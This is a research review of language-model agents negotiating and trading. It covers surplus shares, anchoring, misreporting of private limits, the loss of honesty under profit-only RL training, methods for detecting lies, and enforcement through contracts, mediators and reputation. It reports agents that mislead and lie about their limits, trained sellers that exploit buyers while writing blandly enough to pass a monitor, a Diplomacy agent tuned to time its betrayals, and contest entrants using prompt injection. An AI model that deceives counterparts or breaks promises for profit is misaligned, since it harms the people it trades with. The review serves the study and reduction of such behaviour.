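When buyers faced the same seller in Liang and Xu's games, Qwen3-Max got the largest share of the surplus in all three cases. It was also the worst seller against every buyer, so its 91.4% buyer share in self-play comes from a strong buyer facing a weak seller. Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest bargainer because it averaged 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller against the other companies' models. But Gemini's buyer average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, which Qwen's own average excludes.

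The researchers conclude that a model's bargaining power depends on the opposing model. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that each model has a fairly stable strength in each role, whatever the opponent. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max as the buyer adds 18 to 25 points whichever model is selling. If this pattern holds more widely, a designer could predict the results of most pairings after testing only some of them, but three models are too few for us to be confident that it does.

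The pairing of models also affects the size of the surplus. Efficiency was 91.9% when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro, but above 98% when either of them sold to Qwen3-Max. Yao and colleagues found that mixed pairs collided less often than copies of one model, so self-play can also be misleading about joint gains.

People will choose agents that serve them well, so a designer should also consider which pairings are likely. If delay doesn't reduce either side's payoff and each side picks one of the three models in the table to get the largest share, the buyer does best with Qwen3-Max whichever model the seller uses. The seller's best response is GPT-5.2, which leaves the buyer with a 59.1% share, although GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small enough to be due to chance. These two choices are an equilibrium of what researchers call a meta-game, in which each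 player's move is to choose an agent.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) estimated a larger meta-game with nine language-model agents, as well as learned and hand-written ones, all dividing items that each side valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. The models tested are now old, but testing against a stubborn opponent is still useful because self-play between accommodating agents would never reveal such weaknesses.

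### Anchors, warmth and dominance

An agent's tactics can matter as much as its model. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early test in which language models split resources, traded them and haggled over prices. An agent that pretended to be desperate earned about 20% more against an ordinary GPT-4. Words alone could therefore change a model's offers, but GPT-4 may have been unusually easy to sway.

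Bergemann and colleagues measured price tactics in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, all now several generations old. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, negotiating over the same 600 items, 400 of which had a surplus. Newsroom America's December article, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), is almost certainly about this study.

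OpenAI's o3 got the largest average share in both roles, with 47.2% as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. It also had the highest deal rates, at 98.0% and 95.6%. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per turn. In the $40/$80 game, a seller following this pattern would open at about $122 and drop to about $77 with its next offer. The buyer would see a large concession, but the new price would still give the seller more than 90% of the surplus.

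As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest share of the surplus (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%). Each turn, it closed 67% of the gap between its offer and its limit, compared with 47% for o3. A buyer that could pay $80 and had just offered $40 would next offer about $67 at Flash's rate and $59 at o3's.

These results don't prove that a high opening price caused o3's success. The five models differed in many ways besides their tactics, and the prompt advised all of them to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions. Perhaps o3 was better at following this advice. Firmness also had a drawback for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded more slowly than any other seller and got 72.6% of the surplus but had the lowest deal rate of the five (91.7%).

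Strong bargaining also harmed some partners. In the negotiations with no surplus, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Copies of o3 never sold to each other at a loss.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied tone in *Advancing AI Negotiations* by holding a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 182,812 negotiations, which according to MIT Sloan ranged from simple sales to contracts with several terms. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Some entrants used tricks with no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message to take control of the other side's model.

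An agent can write warmly and still open with a high price. A friendly message concedes nothing and may stop the other side from walking away. But people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The large number of negotiations doesn't remove this problem, because there were only 286 prompt writers to compare. A stronger test would take one prompt, change only its tone, and play both versions against the same opponents.

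The competition also allowed open-ended dialogue. In the supply contracts, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max found nearly all of the surplus without using words, so tone probably matters less when agents can settle everything with numbers.

### Planning, and similar scores from different behavior

Researchers can also change an agent without changing its model by making it plan. *PieArena* tested this in a job-offer negotiation over several terms. Before each message, the agent recorded what each side seemed to want and then set a goal and a tactic.

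Without planning, copies of GPT-5 achieved a normalized joint gain of 0.960, compared with 0.874 for pairs of business students. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754. With planning, GPT-5 hardly improved (0.970), while Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 0.903 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.860. Planning roughly halved the gap between the best and worst of these models. A market operator could offer the same planning steps to everyone to make results depend less on which model each participant uses.

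This test is limited evidence about an open market. It measured joint gain in self-play, so it doesn't show whether planning protects a weak model from a strong one. The researchers also kept only 13 of their initial 326 models, excluding those that failed to walk away when no profitable deal existed, and a real market may include such models.

Two kinds of agent can also reach the same total in very different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had players trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player had ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while the other colors had private values between $0.10 and $1.00. Players could send offers but no text, and each made three proposals.

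In games with three colors, groups of people captured 59% of the best possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%. People mostly proposed to swap equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies usually accepted. It also tended to commit its chips too early, so it couldn't take better trades that came up later.

The researchers also wrote a Bayesian agent, which tracks the probability of each possible set of private values. It rules out values that don't fit the other players' replies and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. Although these agents asked for more chips than they offered and other players often refused, the agents captured 74% to 80% of the possible gain.

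Every group contained only one kind of agent. GPT-4o lost little by being generous to its own copies, because each agent also received generous offers. Against Bayesian agents, it would probably have given away much of its gain. If a benchmark reported only the 59% and the 62%, GPT-4o would seem able to stand in for a person, which is unlikely to be true in a mixed market.

### Trades on behalf of real people

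In a simulation, the agent knows exactly what each outcome is worth to its side. Anthropic's Project Deal dropped this assumption by having Claude agents trade employees' own belongings. The agents made 186 real deals without a person approving each step, and more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found a similar pattern among one company's models. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% of the surplus, compared with 41.9% for a GPT-5-mini buyer.

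A small price difference can be a large share of the surplus when the buyer's and seller's limits are close. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. On a $60 price, that is $1.20, or 3% of the surplus in the game where the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $80. If the limits were $58 and $62, the same $1.20 would be 30% of the surplus.

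Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each offered a book and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agent's ranking captured its owner's tastes. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

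Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. A longer interview would have helped that market more than a better bargaining protocol. Efficiency scores from simulations leave out the loss caused by this lack of knowledge, and that loss may be larger than the differences between protocols.

The researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times and found that changing the model affected outcomes more than changing the instructions. That comparison depends on how different the models and the instructions were. Rewriting a discount factor from 0.9 to 0.4 had a very large effect in the supply contracts, but a request to be friendlier might have almost none. Both of Anthropic's projects used only the company's own models and staff, so they provide little evidence about trade between strangers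 whose agents come from rival companies.

### Testing a protocol across pairings

The most informative way to test a ban on free text is to run every likely pairing of models with and without it, using the same items and reservation prices, and compare the results for each pairing. Three models make nine pairings, because each has to buy from and sell to all three. An overall average is not enough, because it can hide large differences between models. In Liang and Xu's test, the average buyer share changed by 1.3 points, but it rose by 24.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and fell by 5.5 for Gemini 3 Flash.

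The variation in Liang and Xu's cross-company results implies that the test needs about 160 to 420 negotiations per condition, depending on the models, to detect a 5-point difference in the buyer's share. Running 300 for each of nine pairings under two protocols would take 5,400 negotiations.

The agents should include a script that never concedes, to test whether the protocol lets a stubborn agent take everything, and a weak model, to test whether the protocol keeps agents from accepting deals at a loss. Some pairs should have no surplus to divide, because o3 pushed its partners into losses in that situation. Each model should also play with at least one patient prompt and one hurried prompt, in case the protocol's benefit depends on instructions that the designer won't control.

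To estimate how well the results will carry over to models released after the test, the designer can leave one model out, predict its results from the others, and then run it to check the prediction. If the prediction fails, the designer should repeat the test whenever a new model becomes common in the market.

The operator of an open market can safely adopt a rule that improves outcomes for nearly every pairing of models. In the mixed pairs studied by Erdogan and colleagues, exact disclosure helped some pairings and hurt others. A rule with such mixed effects is suitable only if the operator can decide which models take part or apply different rules to different pairs.

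## Misreporting of private information

An agent that wants a better price has a reason to misstate its reservation price, because the other side usually can't check it. Misreporting means stating or implying something false about one's own values, costs or intentions. In the $40/$80 game, where the seller's cost is $40, a seller could do any of the following:

- withhold information, by changing the subject when the buyer asks what the item cost
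- mislead with a true statement, such as "another shop charges $75", to suggest that its own cost is close to that
- state a falsehood, such as "I can't go below $55"
- break a sincere promise, by agreeing to hold the item for the buyer and later selling it to someone else

A seller misreports when it makes a misleading statement or tells a falsehood, but not when it only withholds information, because then it hasn't stated or implied anything false. A promise is a falsehood if the seller never meant to keep it. A sincere promise accurately reported the seller's intentions at the time, even if the seller later lost track of the agreement, as some of the purchasing agents did.

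### What bargaining norms allow

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact. But an official comment says that negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. In a 2016 column for the D.C. Bar, Hope Todd writes that the rule "permits a degree of guile".

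A lawyer can usually say "my client won't take less than $55" when the client would take $40. "The item cost my client $55" is much harder to defend if it is false, and so is an invented rival bid. *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, from the legal training provider PLI, notes that a lawyer may not misstate the size of another offer. Withholding information is normally acceptable. According to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024), a lawyer who discloses too much may even fail to represent the client competently.

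The line is disputed partly because each jurisdiction interprets it differently. It also depends on the listener. PLI explains that the bar association tolerates puffery toward an opponent or a private mediator, but not toward a judge who is mediating. The distinction between claims about a limit and claims about a cost is hard to justify by their effects, since a buyer who believes either claim will pay more. The usual defense is that experienced negotiators discount claims about limits, but an AI agent might take them literally.

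These rules bind lawyers, and nobody has settled whether AI agents should follow them. Most simulated games can't test compliance because the seller's cost is also its limit. Researchers also use their own definitions of lying. The judge in *PieArena* counts a false statement about one's own limit as a lie, but not a vague remark such as "the budget is tight". Lie rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, and an agent with a high rate may be doing what many human negotiators consider normal.

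### Informed agents that mislead and still lose

The grocery game of Miceli-Barone and colleagues is the most detailed test of honesty in bargaining. Five models each bargained with copies of themselves for up to six turns. Each turn, both agents simultaneously submitted a free-text message and a price, and the sealed-price rule described earlier determined whether they traded.

The negotiations covered four information conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model negotiated eight times for every combination of ten goods and four conditions, for a total of 320 negotiations.

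GPT-5.2 then rated the agents on the 0-to-4 honesty scale mentioned earlier, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading without technically lying, and 2 is withholding information without misleading. It also rated the credulity of agents that didn't know the other side's limit, from 0 (questions everything) to 4 (trusts the other side even against its own interest). The table covers the two conditions in which only one side was informed, and counts failed negotiations as zero.

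| Model | Honesty of informed seller | Share of uninformed buyer | Honesty of informed buyer | Share of uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 70.1% | 1.02 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 69.4% | 1.01 | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 66.1% | 1.16 | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 59.2% | 1.26 | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 58.3% | 1.23 | 64.3% |

Informed agents usually misled the other side without lying outright. Uninformed agents were slightly trusting, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69. Yet the uninformed side took more of the surplus in every case. Bargaining theory usually predicts the opposite, because a seller that knows the buyer can pay $80 can hold out for nearly that much.

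Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the reversal to anchoring, the tendency of later numbers to move toward an opening one. On their account, the informed side's claims weren't credible enough to move the price. The uninformed side named an extreme price, which contained no claim to dispute, and the informed side conceded toward it. The uninformed buyers paid less, whereas trusting buyers would have paid more, so the researchers can't be right when they blame the uninformed side's credulity elsewhere in the paper.

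Agents may find it easier to open aggressively when they don't know the other side's limit. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread, and the buyer could pay up to $2.64. The seller opened at $3.20 and the buyer at $1.50. They settled on $2.30, close to the $2.35 midpoint of their opening offers, and the seller got 74% of the surplus. A seller that knew the buyer's limit might have seen no point in asking for more than $2.64, and the midpoint between that and $1.50 is only $2.07. This is a guess, but it would also explain why three of the five models split the surplus almost equally when neither side was informed, since both sides could then open aggressively.

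Other experiments confirm that opening prices matter. In the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues, where informed sellers also did worse, the first price strongly predicted the final one, while how much each side cared about price hardly mattered. In an example from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a GPT-4o seller settled at $2,450 for an apartment after opening at $2,750, but at $2,150 after opening at $2,550. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted this effect better, paying less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases with the same opening price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports an anchoring effect, in negotiations over cameras.

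However, informed agents don't always lose. In the two-message games of Erdogan and colleagues, informed sellers did better when they could make the only offer. The usual prediction that informed agents have an advantage relies on that kind of power, or on their ability to wait. In the grocery game, neither side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because both named prices at the same time, even in the last turn. The uninformed agent's instructions also didn't mention that the other side knew its limit, so it had little reason to expect an opponent to hold out for exactly that amount.

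### Whether misreporting pays

Average profit was almost the same for all five models in the grocery game, although their average honesty ranged from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. This doesn't show that lying is pointless, because when copies of one model divide a surplus, their average share is close to half whatever they say.

Games between different models are more informative. In *PieArena*, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Grok 4 about 11. Models that lied more than their opponents got a slightly larger share of the surplus, an extra 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the gap between their lie rates. The models also differed in other ways, so lying may not have caused the difference. Grok 4 was competitive despite its low lie rate.

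Models often lied more when price was the only issue. The lying rate for o4-mini, run at high reasoning effort, rose from 6.4% in negotiations over several terms to 46.8% in those over price alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. The researchers suggest that an agent with only a price to discuss has to rely on stories about costs, deadlines and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

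An agent can also lose a deal by lying. In one of the price negotiations run by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller misstated its cost to a GPT-5.1 buyer. The two agents failed to trade, although every offer from the buyer was above the seller's true cost.

Honesty doesn't always get a seller a bad deal, either; it depends on the buyer. In the grocery game, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully told the buyer that $1.20 was its minimum for two pounds of bananas, and still sold them for $1.55. The buyer could pay $2.00, so the seller got 44% of the surplus. Liu's scripted opponent, described earlier, would have offered $1.20 and refused to move.

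### What training for profit does

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to bargain. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Honesty didn't affect the reward. They trained a buyer against a frozen seller, then a seller against a frozen buyer, using GRPO and a related method, CISPO. They compared trained and untrained agents on identical pairs of limits. The table shows the results when only the trained side knew both limits.

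| Trained agent | Method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Same change in the $40/$80 game | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −$18 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −$18 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +$14 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +$19 | −0.72 |

Training reversed the earlier pattern, and informed agents exploited their advantage. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, equivalent to $81 in the $40/$80 game, so buyers lost money on average. Deal rates also fell, by 13 percentage points for the GRPO seller and 28 for the CISPO seller.

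An agent's honesty score depends partly on its opponent. Frozen sellers scored about 0.1 lower in some conditions when they faced a trained buyer. The drop in trained buyers' honesty also depends on details of the training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts at the same negotiation. Without this step, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by only 0.18, though the GRPO buyer's still fell by 0.30.

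Liu and colleagues' buyer and the agent that Piche and colleagues trained to exploit a frozen partner, both described earlier, also lied without being rewarded for lying.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices mostly shifted in the seller's favor, and when neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. According to the main text, this self-play reduced total welfare by up to 0.14 of the surplus. In the appendix, however, the 0.14 loss is for the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer, and the loss for two trained copies in the same condition is 0.08.

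After training, the agents' price demands became harsher, but their wording stayed bland. In one scenario, a buyer could pay up to $6.17 for 5 kg of salt and a seller could accept as little as $4.52. The untrained seller wrote that it wanted a fair deal for both sides and asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. The trained seller wrote almost the same thing but asked for $7.00. They traded at $6.50, so the buyer lost $0.33. A monitor that read only the opening messages would have found nothing wrong.

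The judge, which could see the prices, scored the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained seller 0. But the trained seller's opening message made no claim about its limit, and asking for $7.00 isn't a lie. Unless a later message contained a false claim, the judge was penalizing a high price. Some of the measured loss of honesty may therefore be tougher bargaining.

### How far to trust these results

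All of the honesty scores come from one judge model, GPT-5.2, and judge models disagree a lot about lies. *PieArena* had eight models count the lies in the same transcripts, and their agreement was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' correlations with two human annotators on 96 transcripts ranged from 0.21 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.76 for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.72, which makes it a reasonable choice for the grocery game, although *PieArena* tested it on different negotiations and with a different definition of lying. GPT judges also rated GPT models slightly more harshly than other judges did, so it is less likely that GPT-5.2 inflated its own honesty scores.

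The researchers generated 4,561 scenarios with prices up to $10,000 but tested ten of the cheapest, with goods worth only a few dollars each. Agents might behave differently when more money is at stake. They also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so lying couldn't damage an agent's reputation or future deals, and the results probably don't generalize well to long-term trading relationships.

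The training results come from a single small model with its reasoning turned off. The model was a weak bargainer before training. In the salt example, the buyer opened by offering its entire limit. A stronger model would have less to gain from training, but it might learn to deceive more skillfully. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, since the direction was the same for both roles and both training methods.

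### Reducing misreporting

If a reward for profit alone makes agents less honest, a designer can add a penalty for deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Their penalty depends on what the listener ends up believing, which they call belief misalignment. If *b*₀ is the listener's belief before the conversation, *b*ₙ its belief after *n* messages from the speaker, and φ the truth, the penalty for one fact is

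(|φ − *b*ₙ| − |φ − *b*₀|) / *n*.

In the $40/$80 game, suppose the buyer first thinks the seller's limit is $45 and then believes the claim that it is $55. The true limit is $40, so the buyer's error grows from $5 to $15. The measure also detects true statements that mislead. Across 60 dialogues, it correlated better with human ratings of deception (0.79) than a count of deceptive messages did (0.67). But it misses lies that nobody believes, which may have been common in the grocery game, and it relies on a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs.

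Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Its belief misalignment was 0.11, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49, but its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. Imitating a filtered set of dialogues reduced misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept the reward at 0.52. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable, since a much larger Llama model prompted this way had a misalignment of 0.75.

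The house task involves persuasion but no haggling over a price, so it's unclear whether the same training would work in bargaining. An agent that stopped bluffing about its limit might lose money to opponents that kept bluffing. That gives each company a reason not to train its own agent this way, which is why *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) looks to penalties that a marketplace can impose on everyone.

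### Detecting misreporting

In a simulation, the experimenter knows every limit and can check for misreporting directly:

1. Log the truth before the negotiation starts. This includes each agent's limit, any rival offers it really has, and what it knows about the other side. If an agent represents a person, log that person's instructions.
2. Compare stated limits with actual ones. "I can't go below $55" overstates the limit of a seller with a $40 cost by $15, or 37.5% of the surplus in the $40/$80 game. Even a market operator who doesn't know the true limit can notice when a seller makes this claim and then accepts $45.
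3. Use a judge model for claims without figures. *PieArena* makes its judge quote each lie, give the turn and explain which logged fact it contradicts, so that a person can check the result. The judge should label withholding, misleading and lying separately, because an average score can't distinguish a few outright lies from many evasive answers.
4. Check broken promises against the agent's private reasoning from the time it made them. If the agent was already planning to break its promise, it was lying. Liang and Xu used a classifier in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* to find agents that appealed to fairness in public while reasoning about their own profit in private. This evidence is imperfect, since Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes acted against its own written reasoning.
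5. Track prices separately from words. Opening offers, concessions and deals beyond either side's limit would all have revealed the change in the salt seller.
6. Measure who pays. Experimenters can adapt the replay test described earlier by removing the false claim and playing the rest of the negotiation several times. Removing it is a fairer comparison than replacing it with the true limit, because an honest seller could have kept quiet. If the $55 claim ends a negotiation that would have settled at $50, the buyer loses $30 and the seller loses $10, so failed negotiations have to stay in the average.

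## Making promises hold: reputation, contracts, mediators and message checks

Detecting a lie or a broken promise deters the next one only if the agent responsible loses something. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents can promise each other to cooperate, but each still earns more by defecting if there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

A designer can give promises consequences in four ways:

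- Partners remember and respond. After each round, an agent compares what its partner did with what it promised. If the partner broke its word, the agent stops cooperating with it, for a while or for good.
- Third parties share records. Someone logs what each agent did and shows the log to its next partner, who decides how to treat it.
- An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. The agents agree on terms and on a payment for breaking them. Someone then checks what they did and collects the payment.
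- A mediator acts for those who delegate to it. It announces in advance what it will do for every possible set of delegating agents, and each agent then delegates or acts for itself.

### The penalty that makes cooperation pay

Suppose a contract fines an agent *f* points for defecting. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 − *f* and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better if the fine exceeds 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 − *f* and cooperating earns 0, so a fine above 1 is enough. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperating the best choice whatever the other agent does. The table shows an agent's payoffs with a fine of 2.5.

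| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 2.5 | −1.5 |

If the fine goes to the partner instead of an outsider, the threshold is still 2, but a betrayed cooperator gets 2.5 points rather than nothing.

Mistakes in enforcement raise the minimum fine *f* needed to deter defection. If the enforcer catches a share *q* of defections and wrongly fines a share *e* of cooperators, the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)*f* > 2. With *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, the fine has to exceed 2.5, and cooperators lose about 0.25 points a round to mistaken fines.

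A mediator can support cooperation without fines. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 3 points and defecting earns only 1. If the partner acts for itself, delegating earns the same as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by acting for itself.

With memory alone, cooperation requires a point in the next round to be worth at least half a point now (δ ≥ 0.5), as calculated earlier. If partners change every round, the next partner also has to learn about a defection. Suppose a share *r* of future partners see the record and defect in response, while the others cooperate. An agent that always defects then gets 5 points now and an average of 5 − 4*r* in each later round, so cooperating earns at least as many points, after discounting, only if δ*r* ≥ 0.5. With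 δ = 0.8, the record has to reach at least 62.5% of future partners.

### Agreements and betrayal in Diplomacy

An early large test with trained agents used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players need each other's support, but they all move at once and can break any promise. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added two protocols to agents that had learned to play without communicating. One protocol only let a pair of agents agree not to attack each other on the next move, while the other let an agent propose exact moves for both sides.

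The agents simulated the next move under possible agreements and, following Nash's bargaining rule, looked for deals where the product of the two sides' gains over no deal was large. When software made the agreements binding, agents that negotiated peace agreements won up to 56% more often than silent agents, and those that negotiated exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often.

The researchers then let agents break their agreements. One type of agent assumed its partner would keep its word and chose its own best move, even if that broke the agreement. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

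Some agents refused all further agreements with any agent that had broken one, which greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements and sometimes eliminated it. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximized their own chance of winning minus the offender's. When punishers were in the majority, agents that broke agreements at every opportunity won less often than the punishers did.

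Finally, the researchers tuned an agent to choose the best time for a betrayal against six punishers. It kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its exact-move agreements. With peace agreements, it typically waited to betray until about move 82 of a game that lasted about 101 moves, when the gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. It won 1.7% more often than the punishers. If there are no draws, that is about 14.5% of games compared with 14.3%. With exact-move agreements, its advantage was 1.0%.

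This agent won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement. But it chose to break agreements when it was already in a strong position, so that figure overstates how much it gained by breaking them.

Punishment deters betrayal, but it lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is only close to an equilibrium. Breaches are also unusually easy to detect in this game, because every move is public and software can check it against the agreement. By contrast, a buyer that receives poor goods may not be able to tell whether the seller cheated.

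### Four dilemmas and six language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared all four devices on the same language models. They left out cheap talk because it doesn't change which action is the best reply.

The agents played four games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- A public-goods game, in which three players each keep a point or pay it into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally.
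- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower price, plus $2 for the cheaper seller and minus $2 for the other.
- A trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Six models played in every combination, three times each, with instructions to maximize their own points. The repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and agents saw the last three rounds. For contracts and mediators, each agent drafted a proposal and then voted for every proposal it approved of. Agents could still reject the winning contract or decline to delegate to the winning mediator.

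In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Device | Average score | Score after switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| New partners, with records of them and their past partners | 0.227 | – |
| New partners, with records of them only | 0.321 | – |
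| Same partner every round | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the highest average, but their lead over mediators is uncertain. That lead came largely from weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest. The lead disappeared once users switched to better models.

The simulation suggests that competition for profit would strengthen cooperation if one of these devices were in place. However, the simulation only reweights the results of the same six models, so it can't show what would happen if someone trained a new agent to exploit a contract or a mediator.

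Contracts can also be unfair to some agents even when the average payoff is good, because they move points between players and an agent can agree to give up too many. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 for full cooperation. Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62) and may reflect a few bad contracts.

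Theory doesn't explain why the devices performed so differently. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although when partners change, the strongest version of the proof requires the fuller records. Every device also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects and rejects any contract, so the agents still have to settle on the cooperative one.

### Why records worked badly with new partners

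In the trust game, where 10 points is full cooperation and 4 is none, the average score fell from 8.0 when agents had simple records of past behavior to 6.6 when they had fuller ones. Agents that kept the same partner averaged 9.3. In theory, fuller records should have helped, because an agent that defected in the last round may have cheated an honest partner or punished a cheat, and only the partner's own record can show which.

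The models also failed to reward good behavior, so an agent in this population had little reason to build a good record. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history, and they defected against known defectors 80% to 100% of the time.

With simple records in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents averaged 1.54 points when the chance of another round was 70% and 1.32 when it was 90%. A higher chance of another round should make a good record more valuable, so the models probably weren't reasoning about reputation the way the theory assumes. A marketplace might get better results by publishing a simple rating with a clear rule for using it, but the experiment didn't test this.

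Reputation also requires lasting identities. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out that people can create and shut down AI agents at will. If an agent's owner can relaunch it under a new name, a bad record does the owner little harm. Requiring a deposit from newcomers would help, but it would also keep some honest ones out.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

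A fine works only if the contract covers the right actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests three ways of writing a contract, in a game where two players cross a board and use up a chip of the matching color for each square. Neither player starts with any chips of the other's main color. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

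In one version, the players discuss which squares each will pay for. A judge model turns the discussion into a list, which both players must accept. Software then transfers a chip whenever a player reaches a listed square. A player that owes a chip it doesn't have scores zero for the whole game. This penalty discourages reckless promises, but it punishes a simple miscount harshly.

In another version, the conversation serves as the contract. The judge model rereads it at every move and decides whether the agreement covers that square. This lets the players agree on terms that don't fit into a list, but they depend on the judge's interpretation throughout the game, whereas with a list they can correct it before they sign.

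The third version lets players promise each other some of their final points. Suppose one player can finish alone, while a second player needs one of the first player's chips, which is worth 5 points to its owner at the end. If the second player promises 10 points for the chip, the owner gains a net 5 points, and the second player can finish instead of scoring zero. Across these versions, contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

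Without enforcement, a written contract is little better than a promise. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate and carry out catering contracts over several weeks of changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. Depending on the model and setting, agents cheated a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of cases, even when the contract was easy to fulfill. Instructions not to cheat, or incentives from an institution, cut this to 2.8% to 13.1%. Cheating had been profitable, so the agents' own payoffs also fell considerably.

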